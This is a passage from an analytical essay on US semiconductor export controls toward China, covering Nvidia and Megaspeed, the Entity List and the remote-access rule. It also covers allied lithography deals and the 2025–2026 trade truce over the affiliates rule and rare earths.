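Nvidia also tries to shape the controls. Caputo and Curi write that it lobbied hard for H200 sales, and that Jensen Huang largely persuaded Trump and Lutnick of the case for keeping China dependent. The company's two big successes, on the H20 and the H200, both came through the President. But Nvidia does not set the controls, which have cost it billions of dollars and still keep its Blackwell chips out of China. A theory that the company simply buys the policy it wants would have to explain why it keeps losing money to policies that others want.

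BIS also has problems unrelated to anyone's views on China. Reuters reported in August 2025 that thousands of licence applications were stuck there, a backlog one American official called the longest in more than thirty years. In the 2023 fiscal year, BIS had taken an average of 38 days to handle an application. The bureau had lost staff through buyouts and resignations, and had failed to issue rules that companies were expecting. When a licence takes many months, an outsider can't tell whether someone is blocking it or nobody has had time to read it. The division view and the routine model both predict delay, so delay alone is poor evidence for either.

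### The fight over Megaspeed

American officials suspect Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The company rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia. Johnson cites reports that one of its executives helped arrange $12 billion of chip deals with Nvidia.

The government had known about the problem since at least 2024. According to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments, summarised in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), Commerce opened an investigation that year and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The next month Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and Commerce agents inspected Megaspeed's sites with Singapore police and interviewed the executive. Justice then took over the lead in the criminal case.

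According to Caputo and Curi, Trump and other officials received a classified memo in May 2026 about a relationship between Huang and the same executive, whom American intelligence suspected of being a Chinese agent. Bessent, Hegseth and Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, pressed Lutnick and Kessler to act, but they refused. Trump approved action that month and again in August, but Commerce still did nothing.

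On 5 November the officials met in the White House Situation Room. Bessent asked why Commerce was resisting, and the others took his side. Lutnick seemed to agree, then said quietly that he needed to check with the President, so the group went to the Oval Office that afternoon. Lutnick argued that the controls would "start a trade war with China", but Trump approved the controls for the third time that year. Outside the room, Lutnick offered to "develop some options and come back", but six days later nothing had happened.

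Most of this comes from people on the winning side of the argument, who had reason to make Lutnick look obstructive. A Commerce spokesperson denied that Bessent had confronted him. But Bessent confirmed the main point on CNBC on 13 November, saying that his own department, Defense, State and the trade office had wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List for months, "but Commerce has the pen" (Lotz, 2026, *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*).

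Bessent's explanation is odd in one way, because Commerce does not decide alone who goes on the Entity List. A committee of Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury can add a company by majority vote. With the Treasury voting, Bessent's side had three votes out of five. Without it, they had two out of four, and Energy's vote would have decided the matter. Bessent did not mention Energy. Perhaps the committee never voted. Having the pen roughly means that Commerce chairs the committee and BIS publishes the listings, so a secretary who doesn't want a decision can avoid one without winning any argument.

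Commerce can reasonably defend not putting Megaspeed on the Entity List. Nvidia had already stopped selling to the company in June 2025, prosecutors were building a case, and agencies sometimes delay a public listing to avoid disturbing an investigation. But Nvidia's decision bound only Nvidia, while a listing would have covered everyone who handles American chips, including the server makers and resellers that most of the chips pass through. Site visits had also made it fairly clear to Megaspeed that Washington was interested.

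On 16 November, Trump suggested another reason, that Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China. He added, "I understand both sides of it". The remark makes it less clear that Lutnick disobeyed him. One of Caputo and Curi's sources said that Lutnick had earlier met Trump in private and changed Trump's mind. Trump may therefore have approved the controls in a group meeting, accepted a delay when alone with Lutnick, and been content with both.

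### Who wrote the November rule, and when

Huang resigned from Nvidia on 12 November, after reports of extramarital relationships, including the one with the former Megaspeed executive. BIS dated the announcement of its rule (RIN 0694-AK50) Sunday, 15 November, and filed the rule the next day. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal.

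Officials had already drafted this response. The rule runs to 132 pages, too long to write over a weekend. The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access*, from late August, reports that a small group in the administration had been working on it in recent weeks. On the day Huang resigned, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* described it as nearly finished and noted that it could help Commerce answer its critics. The draft was therefore at least eleven weeks old, and the idea was much older. BIS had known about the gap since 2023, and the House had passed a bill by Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, to extend export controls to remote access.

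Accounts of who wrote the measure differ slightly. BIS credits the Treasury and the National Security Council, while China Money Network writes that the Treasury and State helped draft it. The council and State contributors may be the same people, since Rubio runs both the State Department and, as national security adviser, the council's staff. BIS's own contribution is less clear. Its announcement may have exaggerated others' role, because Lutnick had warned that the measure would anger Beijing, and China's commerce ministry did threaten to retaliate. Still, Bessent's complaint and BIS's disclaimer both indicate that the push came from outside Commerce, even though they come from opposite sides of the quarrel.

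The rule gives several of the interests involved something they want. Its central provision, which restricts chips for data centres that serve Chinese-owned companies, would please supporters of strict controls. Morrison Foerster explains that operators cannot avoid it by spreading the work over several sites, because the rule counts data centres that share resources as one system. The provision also applies to a data centre that takes on Chinese customers after buying the chips.

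For sales to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, the rule requires licences regardless of who the data centre's customers are, but exempts buyers with American headquarters or an American parent if the exporter reports the sale. An American cloud company can therefore keep building in Malaysia without a licence, while a local rival has to apply for one. The exemption has a security rationale, because Washington can punish an American company more easily than a Malaysian one. It also gives American companies an advantage, which the run-faster camp has always wanted.

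The rule repeals most of the diffusion rule, including its controls on model weights. Nvidia and other companies had fought the diffusion rule from the start. Officials who wanted to restrict China, help American cloud companies or undo a Biden policy could all support the same text.

### Huang's return

On Sunday 22 November, President Trump called for Huang's return, posting that it would be good for both Nvidia and the country. *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026) reports that the board reinstated him the next day, after what the company called input from senior government officials. Huang had been out of the job for eleven days.

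Citing the attorney general, Trump said that nothing the government had found showed Huang breaking the law and that having him back would not endanger national security. American intelligence officials' suspicion about the former Megaspeed executive remains an allegation. Huang has said he does not believe it, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026), though he now accepts that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips.

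A unified actor could have done all this on purpose, closing the gap that Chinese companies were using and then putting the most capable person back in charge of the country's most important chip company. Trump's post after the decision fits this reading, because he told Nvidia to continue its internal investigation into its compliance with export controls and offered it no relief from the new rule. The evidence for a bargain is weak, since nothing public shows that Nvidia gave anything in return.

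But the order of events looks less like a plan. In May officials considered Huang's relationship serious enough for a classified warning to the President. In November the President declared the matter harmless while his Justice Department was still investigating Megaspeed. Bessent and Hegseth's concern apparently carried little weight with Trump when the question was who should run Nvidia. On 3 December he also posted that the investigators' inquiry into Nvidia should be "strong, tough, and concise". A BIS official deciding on Nvidia's next licence now knows how the President feels about its chief executive, whatever the regulations require reviewers to consider.

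### Doctrine, opportunity or division

The scandal explains the timing of the November rule quite well, but little of its content. Commerce needed to show it was acting, and it had a nearly finished rule. Without the scandal, the draft might have waited for months, as the Megaspeed listing had, but its provisions would probably have been much the same.

Doctrine better explains the content, since two administrations had tried to close the same gap. Morrison Foerster describes a long trend towards tighter controls since October 2022, "albeit in fits and starts". This is some evidence of a shared aim, but not enough to show a doctrine, because the government left the gap open for so long.

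Division within the government best explains the last part of that wait. Four senior officials wanted action and the President had agreed to it, but the department with the authority did not act. Neither a doctrine nor a bargain with Beijing gives reason to expect a cabinet secretary to publicly blame a colleague, or an agency to put other departments' names on its own rule.

The political scientist Stephen Krasner objected to this kind of explanation in 1972, arguing that Allison's approach lets presidents off too lightly. A president chooses the department heads, decides whom to listen to, and can overrule any of them, so officials' quarrels matter mainly where the president doesn't care. The objection has some force here. Trump appointed Lutnick, listened to him in private and kept him in office after the three approvals had come to nothing. If Trump had badly wanted Megaspeed on the Entity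 List in May, he could have ordered it and checked that it was done. The delay may therefore reflect his own uncertainty about whether to risk the truce with China, with Lutnick and Bessent each arguing one side.

Krasner's argument works less well for the details. A president can settle whether to restrict data centres in Malaysia, but he is unlikely to have views on how to count linked sites or what to do with what remains of the diffusion rule. Officials settle those details, which can determine how much a rule restricts.

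The rivals can also keep fighting over a rule after it is published. Lutnick's opponents wrote the November rule, but he will administer it, and Wang points out that it gives him wide discretion over which buyers need more safeguards. Data centres that already provide significant computing power to Chinese-owned companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, to obtain licences. Commerce will decide those applications first, and the Treasury, which helped write the rule according to BIS, has no regular place in licence reviews.

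## Exceptions, licences and deals with allies under the denial doctrine

Although Sullivan wanted strong chip controls kept out of negotiations, the Biden administration negotiated over them with allied governments and companies for much of its term. It exempted whole countries from parts of one rule, let Korean and Taiwanese companies keep supplying their factories in China, and left a leading Chinese memory-chip maker off the Entity List. These may have been compromises in pursuit of a fixed aim. But if officials were giving up parts of the aim itself, the Biden years look more like the Trump years than Sullivan suggests.

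### The understanding with the Netherlands and Japan

American companies dominate several kinds of chipmaking machine, but not lithography machines, which project a circuit's pattern onto silicon. Dutch and Japanese firms had more than 99 percent of the world market for the main lithography machines in 2019, according to CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*. An American ban alone would not have stopped those sales. It might also have encouraged Dutch and Japanese firms to develop substitutes for the American machines that China could no longer buy. CSIS thought China would probably need decades to replace the American equipment by itself, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help.

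Washington therefore wanted the Netherlands and Japan to restrict their own lithography machines and to stop their companies from filling the gap that American firms had left. It could have tried to compel them, but the October 2022 rule applied the foreign direct product rule to chips and not to the machines that make them, and the White House kept pressing allies to restrict the machines (Swanson, 2023, *Netherlands and Japan Said to Join U.S. in Curbing Chip Technology*). Both governments agreed to restrict them on 27 January 2023, after talks in Washington.

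None of the three governments announced the agreement, and some officials preferred to call it an "understanding" because they had not settled the details. Two months later the Dutch and Japanese governments said they would introduce new controls. Neither named China or mentioned a deal with the United States, probably to reduce the risk of Chinese retaliation, according to CSIS's *Japan and the Netherlands Announce Plans for New Export Controls*.

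The United States seems to have offered mostly secrecy and a willingness to lose sales first. In December 2022 it also put Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, China's most advanced lithography company, on the Entity List. CSIS thought this had probably helped win over the Dutch and Japanese governments. The listing held back a possible competitor to their toolmakers and served the denial doctrine equally well. Nothing in this exchange appears to have given China more than it would otherwise have had.

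A concession is more likely to be found in the choice of machines that the allies agreed to restrict. In 2021 a commission set up by Congress recommended a presumption of denial for the most advanced lithography machines and for the second most advanced kind, called "immersion" machines. By December 2024, among immersion machines, the countrywide limit covered only the Twinscan NXT:2000i, a fairly recent model made by the Dutch company ASML, and more advanced models, as government sources told the think tank CSIS for its *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*. The terms haven't been published, so outsiders can't tell whether American officials accepted the higher threshold to get Dutch agreement or wanted it themselves.

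### Exemptions in return for matching controls

Washington also used threats. A foreign product is usually exempt from American export rules if controlled American parts make up no more than 25 percent of its value. In October 2023 BIS cut that allowance to zero for certain lithography machines to force the Netherlands to expand its controls, according to Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance*. The December 2024 rule went much further by presuming that every chip in the world had been made with at least one American tool, so a foreign chipmaking machine that contained a single chip could need an American licence.

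BIS claimed authority over nearly all such machines but then exempted some exports. For the most advanced machines, an exporter needs no American licence if it ships from one of 33 listed countries, or from any other country that controls the same item and reviews licence applications under the same policy. The exemption depends on where the machine is shipped from, so ASML can ship from the Netherlands under Dutch rules but would need an American licence to ship the same machine from Malaysia. Earlier in 2024, ASML had threatened to leave the Netherlands, and CSIS points out that the rule made leaving less attractive.

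The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024), a consultancy's memo to clients, describes a deal in which Japan and the Netherlands would announce their own controls "in exchange for carve-outs". This was bargaining, but each side was offering either a restriction on China or the authority to run one. China gains nothing from the exemption if Dutch officials block the same machines that American officials would have blocked.

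South Korea's treatment suggests that BIS took the condition seriously. In July 2024, people familiar with the plans expected South Korea to get the same exemption as Japan and the Netherlands, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US exempts allies from new China chip equipment export rule* (2024). The final rule left South Korea out because it had not adopted equivalent controls, and officials told CSIS they hoped the exemption would encourage it to join.

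Germany doesn't fit this pattern. Rhodium Group notes that it had also resisted matching the American controls, yet it received an exemption. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained that the exempt governments belong to multilateral export control regimes, such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, and have the authority to control the equipment. South Korea also belongs to that arrangement but was not exempted, so BIS did not apply its stated reason evenly. BIS may have exempted Germany in the expectation that it would cooperate later, since the exemption could be withdrawn.

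The allied controls also had gaps, and Washington had granted the exemptions before it got everything it wanted in return. American negotiators badly wanted to stop foreign engineers from servicing the advanced machines that Chinese factories already owned, because those machines produce fewer and fewer usable chips without maintenance. In July 2025 Rhodium Group reported that ASML and Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest toolmaker, could still service equipment that SMIC relied on for advanced chips.

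### What the delay cost

Defenders reply that controls would have achieved little without allies. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, said in December 2024 that she had to "make damn sure China can’t just buy this stuff from Japan or Korea". On this view, exempting an ally that runs its own controls is how a denial doctrine works when several countries make the equipment.

Critics are more concerned about the delay. The Japanese controls took effect in July 2023 and the main Dutch ones in September, nearly a year after the American rule, and Chinese factories bought equipment in the meantime. Rhodium Group found that the average price of the lithography machines China imported rose by more than 200 percent between early 2022 and early 2024, while the average price of ASML's comparable machines worldwide rose by about 20 percent. Most of the difference came from Chinese buyers choosing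 much more advanced machines.

The trend peaked in the second half of 2023 and levelled off in 2024, once all three countries had controls in place. The data support both sides, because Chinese companies stockpiled while the allies negotiated, but the allied controls then seem to have worked, at least partly.

Chinese companies also stockpiled high-bandwidth memory before BIS restricted it. Reuters reported in late July 2024 that Washington would probably impose restrictions, and the stockpiling had begun by early August, according to CSIS. BIS issued the rule on 2 December and gave exporters until the end of the month to comply. Buyers had about five months' warning, nearly as long as the delay BIS had rejected for the 2022 rule. ChinaTalk's *Biden’s Final Export Control Salvo Misfires*, a discussion with the chip analyst Dylan Patel and Greg Allen of CSIS, raises the possibility that this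 buying had already made parts of the new rule obsolete.

Washington might have avoided the first delay by compelling its allies. Rhodium Group thinks the United States could have relied on its extraterritorial powers alone in 2024. But using them against the Dutch in October 2022 would have risked a fight with the government whose engineers and licensing officials Washington needed most. The critics are right that delay did harm, but negotiating with allies did not cause all of the delay. An administration that wants the largest possible lead can still be slow, and CSIS observes that the United States and its allies updated the controls only about once a year, while Chinese companies responded within weeks.

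### Korean and Taiwanese factories in China

Under the October 2022 rule, BIS would presume denial of licences to supply advanced equipment to Chinese-owned factories in China, but it would review applications case by case if the factory's owner came from a more trusted country. Shortly afterwards, BIS gave Korean and Taiwanese companies one-year permissions to keep buying American equipment for their Chinese plants. The main beneficiaries were Samsung and SK Hynix, which make much of their memory in China, and TSMC, which has a factory in Nanjing.

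This exception fits a doctrine if the aim is to hold back China's own chipmakers. A Samsung plant in Xi'an does not directly help SMIC make better chips, and closing it would have disrupted the world's supply of memory. According to CSIS, Estevez said in February 2023 that the companies would probably face "a cap on the levels that they can grow to in China", but that the cap would depend partly on what Chinese companies were doing. That sounds more like a sliding scale than a fixed ceiling, and Estevez, the official in charge of the controls, said it only months after Sullivan had rejected sliding scales.

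In October 2023 BIS made the Korean permissions open-ended by naming the plants "validated end users", which can receive approved equipment without a licence for each shipment. TSMC's plant got the same status the following year. Officials more likely wanted to spare allied companies and the memory market, in keeping with the "calibrated approach" BIS had described for chips, than to win South Korea's cooperation. If they had been bargaining hard for that cooperation, they would have made the permissions depend on South Korea adopting equivalent equipment controls, which it still lacked in December 2024.

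In late August and early September 2025, the Trump administration told the three companies that their plants would lose these open-ended permissions on 31 December. BIS said it intended to license what the plants needed to keep running, but not equipment to expand them or upgrade their technology. Around the deadline, all three companies received licences covering 2026.

In practice the plants kept operating under a stricter limit. The new limit is closer to a denial doctrine than Biden's arrangement was, and it came from the administration that had just agreed to take 15 percent of Nvidia's H20 revenue. The companies must also ask Washington for permission every year. Officials could decide each renewal on technical grounds or withhold it while they negotiate with Seoul or Taipei about something else.

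### Licences for the suppliers of Huawei and SMIC

Many American suppliers got licences to keep selling to companies on the Entity List. According to press reports of figures that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in October 2021, the Commerce Department approved 113 licences worth about $61 billion for Huawei's suppliers and 188 worth about $42 billion for SMIC's suppliers between November 2020 and April 2021. It granted 69 percent of the Huawei applications and more than 90 percent of those for SMIC.

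Those sums are too large to be the value of what the companies shipped. Huawei spent about $11 billion with American suppliers in 2018, its last full year before the listing, so $61 billion would have covered more than five years of purchases at that rate. SMIC's entire revenue in 2020 was about $3.9 billion, less than a tenth of the value of its suppliers' licences.

Licence totals can exceed actual sales because each applicant states the most it might want to ship over the life of the licence, usually four years. It has every reason to estimate generously, since it would need a new licence to ship more. Some approved sales never happen, and competing suppliers often apply for the same business. If three memory makers each get permission to sell Huawei $1 billion of chips, and Huawei buys $1 billion in total, the licences add up to $3 billion.

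Approval rates are also hard to interpret. A strict policy can produce a high rate by deterring applications, and the rate does not show how advanced the goods were. Under the rules at the time, reviewers of sales to SMIC were to presume denial for items uniquely required to make chips at 10 nanometres or below, and to judge most other items case by case. Foreign-made items for Huawei also got case-by-case review if they could support only 4G or older networks and devices. Reviewers who followed these policies would have approved many sales.

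The better criticism is that the policies relied on buyers' word about how they would use the tools. Many machines that make 28-nanometre chips can also help make 7-nanometre ones. The research firm SemiAnalysis, which CSIS quotes, accused SMIC of buying tools for its older production lines and then using them on its most advanced ones. SMIC was selling 7-nanometre chips by July 2022. This is evidence that the controls had gaps, but it doesn't show that anyone sold exemptions from them. American suppliers got the revenue, and there is no sign that Beijing gave anything for the licences.

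Trump was president for the first half of the period and Biden for the second, and it ended well over a year before Sullivan called for the largest possible lead. Approvals stayed high for a while. Michael McCaul, the committee's Republican chairman, said in 2023 that BIS had approved more than $23 billion of licences for blacklisted Chinese companies in the first quarter of 2022 and denied only 8 percent of applications. But in May 2024 the Commerce Department revoked licences that had let Intel and Qualcomm sell laptop and phone chips to Huawei. The Biden administration seems to have moved slowly to a strict policy on Huawei, after years of letting American companies keep much of their business with it.

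### The companies left off the Entity List

In December 2024 BIS added 140 organisations to the Entity List, including nearly every major Chinese supplier of chipmaking equipment. It did not add CXMT, China's leading maker of working memory (DRAM). CSIS considers CXMT one of only two Chinese firms with a credible path to advanced high-bandwidth memory. The omission is odd because the same rule restricted high-bandwidth memory to slow Chinese AI.

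Digitimes, a Taiwanese trade publication, reported that Japan had played a crucial role in keeping CXMT off the list. Silicon UK's *US Exempted China DRAM Makers From Controls ‘Under Pressure From Japan’* relays a similar account from Hong Kong and adds that Japan had a motive because Tokyo Electron is a major supplier to CXMT. It also says Washington had originally considered listing CXMT. The evidence for Japanese pressure is thin. Digitimes relied on people in China's supply chain, who would not normally know what Tokyo told Washington, and CSIS calls the report unconfirmed.

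CSIS gives more weight to commercial motives. CXMT had expanded from 70,000 wafers (the silicon discs on which chips are made) a month in 2022 to 200,000 in 2024, and the toolmakers did not want to lose such a large customer. American toolmakers would have had the same reason to keep selling to CXMT as Japanese ones.

Although CXMT is not listed, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted it by changing the definition of advanced DRAM. The earlier definition depended on how closely a chip's features were packed, so a factory could get around it by making memory cells more compact or stacking them in layers. Under the new definition, DRAM is advanced if its memory cells are smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres or if it holds more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre. The second test covers stacked memory. An exporter who knows that a CXMT factory makes such chips therefore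 needs a licence to supply it.

A rule about what a factory makes is weaker than a listing because it depends on what the exporter "knows", and so on the factory telling the truth. But listed companies can also evade controls. BIS listed YMTC, China's leading maker of flash storage, in December 2022, and industry sources told CSIS that its network still obtained most American equipment through shell companies. One of the companies involved was its subsidiary XMC, reportedly Huawei's main partner for high-bandwidth memory. BIS listed XMC in December 2024, but also created a licence exception, initially available only to XMC, that lets it buy equipment for older chips. Exporters must notify BIS 45 days before each shipment, and BIS expected 306 such notices a year.

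So listing CXMT might have slowed it less than critics assume. But by August 2026 it was the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker, according to Evertiq's *CXMT sues Pentagon over ‘Chinese military company’ designation* (2026). The Pentagon had put CXMT on its own list of companies with ties to the Chinese military in January 2025 and kept it there after a review in June 2026, but the Commerce Department had still not listed it.

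By then the Trump administration had held off listing CXMT, the AI developer DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies flagged as security risks, according to Shepardson (2026), in *Trump’s Commerce chief Lutnick criticized over chip exports after Nvidia CEO resignation*. As of 12 November 2026, BIS had posted no additions since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade.

There is also an allegation of company pressure. In a letter to Lutnick, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, cited reports that his department suspended its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's general counsel got in touch (Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Tells Lutnick* (2026)). The reported suspension may just have been the department handing the criminal case to the Justice Department.

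### Bargaining over means and over the aim

A government bargains over means when it gives something up to make a control work better, for instance by letting the Dutch run their own licensing if they deny China the same machines. It bargains over the aim when it lets China have more computing power, or more of the equipment to produce it, in return for something that limits neither. The exemptions for Japan and the Netherlands are mostly bargains over means. Trump's rescue of ZTE at Xi's request and the government's share of Nvidia's revenue have nothing to do with making controls work better.

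Bargaining with allies is different from bargaining with China. Japan and the Netherlands could make the American controls succeed or fail, so the United States had to offer them something whatever its doctrine was. China is the target of the controls and usually negotiates for fewer of them.

CXMT is the hardest case to classify because the answer depends partly on what Japan would have done. If Japan had said it would keep licensing sales to CXMT whatever Washington did, American toolmakers would have lost a customer from a listing without CXMT being denied much equipment, and leaving the company off the list would have been a sensible decision about means. If Washington could have had Japan's cooperation but chose to protect the toolmakers' sales instead, it gave up part of the aim.

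Japanese pressure might explain why BIS spared one memory maker in 2024, but not why it then listed no companies for more than a year while over 100 flagged firms awaited a decision.

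## Whether controls moved with US–China negotiations in 2025 and 2026

The long pause in Entity List additions began in October 2025, the same month the United States and China agreed a trade truce. Washington may have stopped listing Chinese companies to protect the truce, or the two may be unrelated. The same doubt applies to most changes to the controls since January 2025, because the two governments were negotiating for much of that time. The table lists the main changes alongside the talks closest to them in time.

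| Date | Change | Nearest negotiation | What China gave or threatened | Reversed later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Tightened: AI diffusion rule | None | Nothing known | Yes, from May 2025 |
| April 2025 | Tightened: H20 licence letter | Geneva, a month later | New controls on seven rare earths | Yes, in July |
| May 2025 | Loosened: Commerce drops the diffusion rule | Geneva, days earlier | Nothing known | No |
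| Late May 2025 | Tightened: chip-design software | Between Geneva and London | Slow magnet deliveries | Yes, in July |
| July 2025 | Loosened: chip-design software | London, weeks earlier | Some rare-earth sales | No |
| July 2025 | Loosened: H20 | Stockholm, two weeks later | Possibly magnets; officials disagree | No, but Beijing then blocked purchases |
| August 2025 | Tightened: equipment for foreign-owned factories in China | Madrid, about two weeks later | Nothing known | Partly, through yearly licences |
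| 29 September 2025 | Tightened: affiliates rule | Madrid, two weeks earlier | New rare-earth controls on 9 October | Yes, in November |
| 10 November 2025 | Loosened: affiliates rule suspended | Kuala Lumpur and Busan, late October | A pause in the 9 October controls | No |
| December 2025 and January 2026 | Loosened: H200 | Busan, more than a month earlier | Nothing in the published truce terms | No |
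| 31 May 2026 | Tightened: guidance on Chinese-owned firms abroad | Beijing summit, the same month | A complaint | No |
| 9 November 2026 | Loosened: affiliates suspension extended | Washington summit, six weeks earlier | The same extension of its own pause | No |
| 16 November 2026 | Tightened: remote-access rule | Shenzhen summit, three days later | A threat, then a longer minerals pause | No |

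### Why closeness in time proves little

Nearly every change to the controls came close to a negotiation, but this is weak evidence of a link because the talks were so frequent. In 2025 the two sides met in Geneva in May, London in June, Stockholm in July, Madrid in September and Kuala Lumpur in October, and Trump met Xi in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. The longest gap between rounds, from London to Stockholm, was 48 days. Any date between Geneva and Busan was therefore within 24 days of a meeting, so changes made on random dates would have shown a similar pattern.

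Some of the changes probably coincided with the negotiations by chance. Commerce dropped the diffusion rule within days of the Geneva talks, but China gained no legal right to buy chips because the earlier limits still applied to it. A Chinese entity also came off the Entity List around the time BIS suspended the affiliates rule. Caixin's *美国暂停50%股权穿透监管规则一年 一家中国实体移出“实体清单”* (2025) reports that BIS approved a return to normal business ten days after the electronics distributor Arrow took action. The removal may be linked to the negotiations, since the two governments had discussed individual company cases, but Arrow's own efforts could be enough to explain it.

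A participant's account or an agreed text that connects two measures is better evidence of an exchange. Matching expiry dates are also evidence if there is no technical reason for them. Lutnick's public explanation is good evidence that the United States traded the design-software controls for magnets. Officials contradicted one another about the H20, and no agreed text has appeared. There is even less evidence that the H200 approval was a trade with Beijing, which discouraged purchases of the chip.

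### The affiliates rule

The affiliates rule is the best test case because the evidence on it is unusually complete. Before 29 September 2025, the Entity List covered a listed company's branches in the same country, but not a legally separate subsidiary unless the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed that too. A listed company could therefore set up a new subsidiary and keep buying through it until BIS listed the subsidiary. BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) extended the controls to companies at least half owned by listed entities, the same threshold the Treasury already used for its financial sanctions.

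This test adds together the stakes of listed companies, so if one owns 30 percent of a chip designer and another owns 25 percent, the rule covers the designer. The rule also applies down a chain of ownership. If a listed company owns half of a second company, which owns half of a third, the rule covers the third, although the listed company's indirect share of it is only a quarter.

The rule doesn't cover a company whose listed owner has a 49 percent stake, but BIS told exporters to treat a large minority stake as a warning sign. An exporter who knows that a customer has a listed owner but doesn't know the size of the stake must find out, use a licence exception or apply for a licence, and exporters can be liable even for honest mistakes.

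The rule brought some 20,000 Chinese companies under the restrictions, according to Caixin's *Export Rule That Roped in 20,000 Chinese Firms* (2025). Yet the Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that suspending it for a year would avoid only 245 licence applications. Both figures could be right, because many of those firms probably buy little that needs a licence, and some exporters would drop a doubtful customer rather than apply. If so, much of the harm to Chinese firms would have come from losing suppliers, which the bureau's estimate doesn't include.

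Officials probably did not write the affiliates rule just to trade it away. Docket numbers at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) appear to begin with a date, and this rule's begins 250509, or 9 May 2025, the day before the Geneva talks opened. For the suspension, its extension and BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), that date is no more than nine days before BIS filed the document. By the same measure, the affiliates rule appears to have waited 143 days to be filed.

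Officials may have held the rule back while they negotiated, or the agencies may have spent the summer arguing over it. Either way, they did not improvise it in response to the Madrid talks. BIS also asked for comments on whether the ownership threshold should be lower than half, which suggests its staff expected the rule to last.

### China's rare-earth controls

On 9 October, ten days after the affiliates rule, China announced new export controls in six notices. They covered rare earths, along with related equipment and technology, lithium batteries and superhard materials, according to Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025). MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) required exporters to get Chinese approval even for some goods made outside China, notably chip and AI devices, if they contained magnet or coating materials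 with traces of certain Chinese rare earths. (MOFCOM is China's commerce ministry.)

White & Case's *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls* (2025) notes that the ministry had never before applied its export controls outside China, and describes China's new 50 percent ownership rule as a direct response to the American one. China had in effect copied two American methods, control over foreign-made goods and control through ownership, and applied them to materials that American manufacturers could not easily replace.

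MOFCOM called its controls "normal actions" to improve its export control system. In the same statement, it complained that since the Madrid talks the United States had listed more Chinese entities and extended the restrictions to thousands of companies through the affiliates rule. Mayer Brown reports that a ministry spokesman presented the Chinese controls partly as a response to that rule. The ministry issued six detailed notices within ten days of the rule, so it had probably prepared much of the material earlier and used the rule as the occasion to release it.

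The United States responded on 10 October by announcing export controls on all critical software and 100 percent tariffs. Caixin's *Beijing Defends Rare Earth Curbs as U.S. Threatens New Tariffs* (2025) reports that China's commerce ministry then promised to retaliate against the tariffs. Both governments were now threatening measures that went well beyond the rule that had started the dispute.

### The autumn truce

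After the Kuala Lumpur talks and the Busan meeting, MOFCOM published a numbered list of the results. Under the second item, the United States would suspend the affiliates rule and China would suspend its 9 October controls, each for one year.

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) contains both promises too, in separate lists of Chinese and American actions. China also promised general licences for exports of rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite, an end to its investigations of American chip companies, and purchases of 25 million tonnes of soybeans a year from 2026 to 2028. Among other things, the United States cut its tariffs on Chinese goods by ten percentage points and suspended its measures against Chinese shipping. The affiliates rule was the only export control on the American list.

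Bessent announced the suspension in a Fox Business interview on 30 October. ArentFox Schiff's *Was It a Bird, Was It a Plane?* (2025) points out that the news did not come from BIS, which had issued the rule and did not file the formal suspension until 10 November. *United States and China Negotiate One Year Trade Deal*, from another law firm, says Washington gave the suspension "in return for" China's delay of its own controls.

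In September, BIS determined, after consulting four other departments, that the old standard did not adequately protect national security. It restored that standard in November without ever claiming that the risk had fallen. It did not name China or the truce, and it scheduled the new rule to return automatically on 10 November 2026.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) then extended the suspension until 10 January 2027, again without giving a reason. China extended its pause on the October rare-earth controls to the same day, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). BIS is very unlikely to have chosen that date through an independent review of how Chinese companies use subsidiaries. As of December 2026, the affiliates rule remains suspended and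 will return in January unless BIS acts again.

This was clearly an exchange, but a narrow one, because each government shelved a control that was only weeks old. China's April 2025 controls on seven rare earths were still in force in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026). The White House had said that the promised general licences would amount to removing the controls China had imposed since 2023. Chinese officials still decide who gets those licences, so Beijing can slow deliveries without formally ending the truce.

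Returning to the position of early September was still a success for China. It had made the United States withdraw a security rule by threatening to restrict supplies, and had shown other American agencies that their next rule might bring a similar threat. China's commerce ministry also wanted the suspension to last beyond its first year. Xinhua's *China says U.S. pause on 50-percent ownership rule is important step* (2025) quotes the ministry as saying that the two countries would discuss what came afterwards.

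### The summits of 2026

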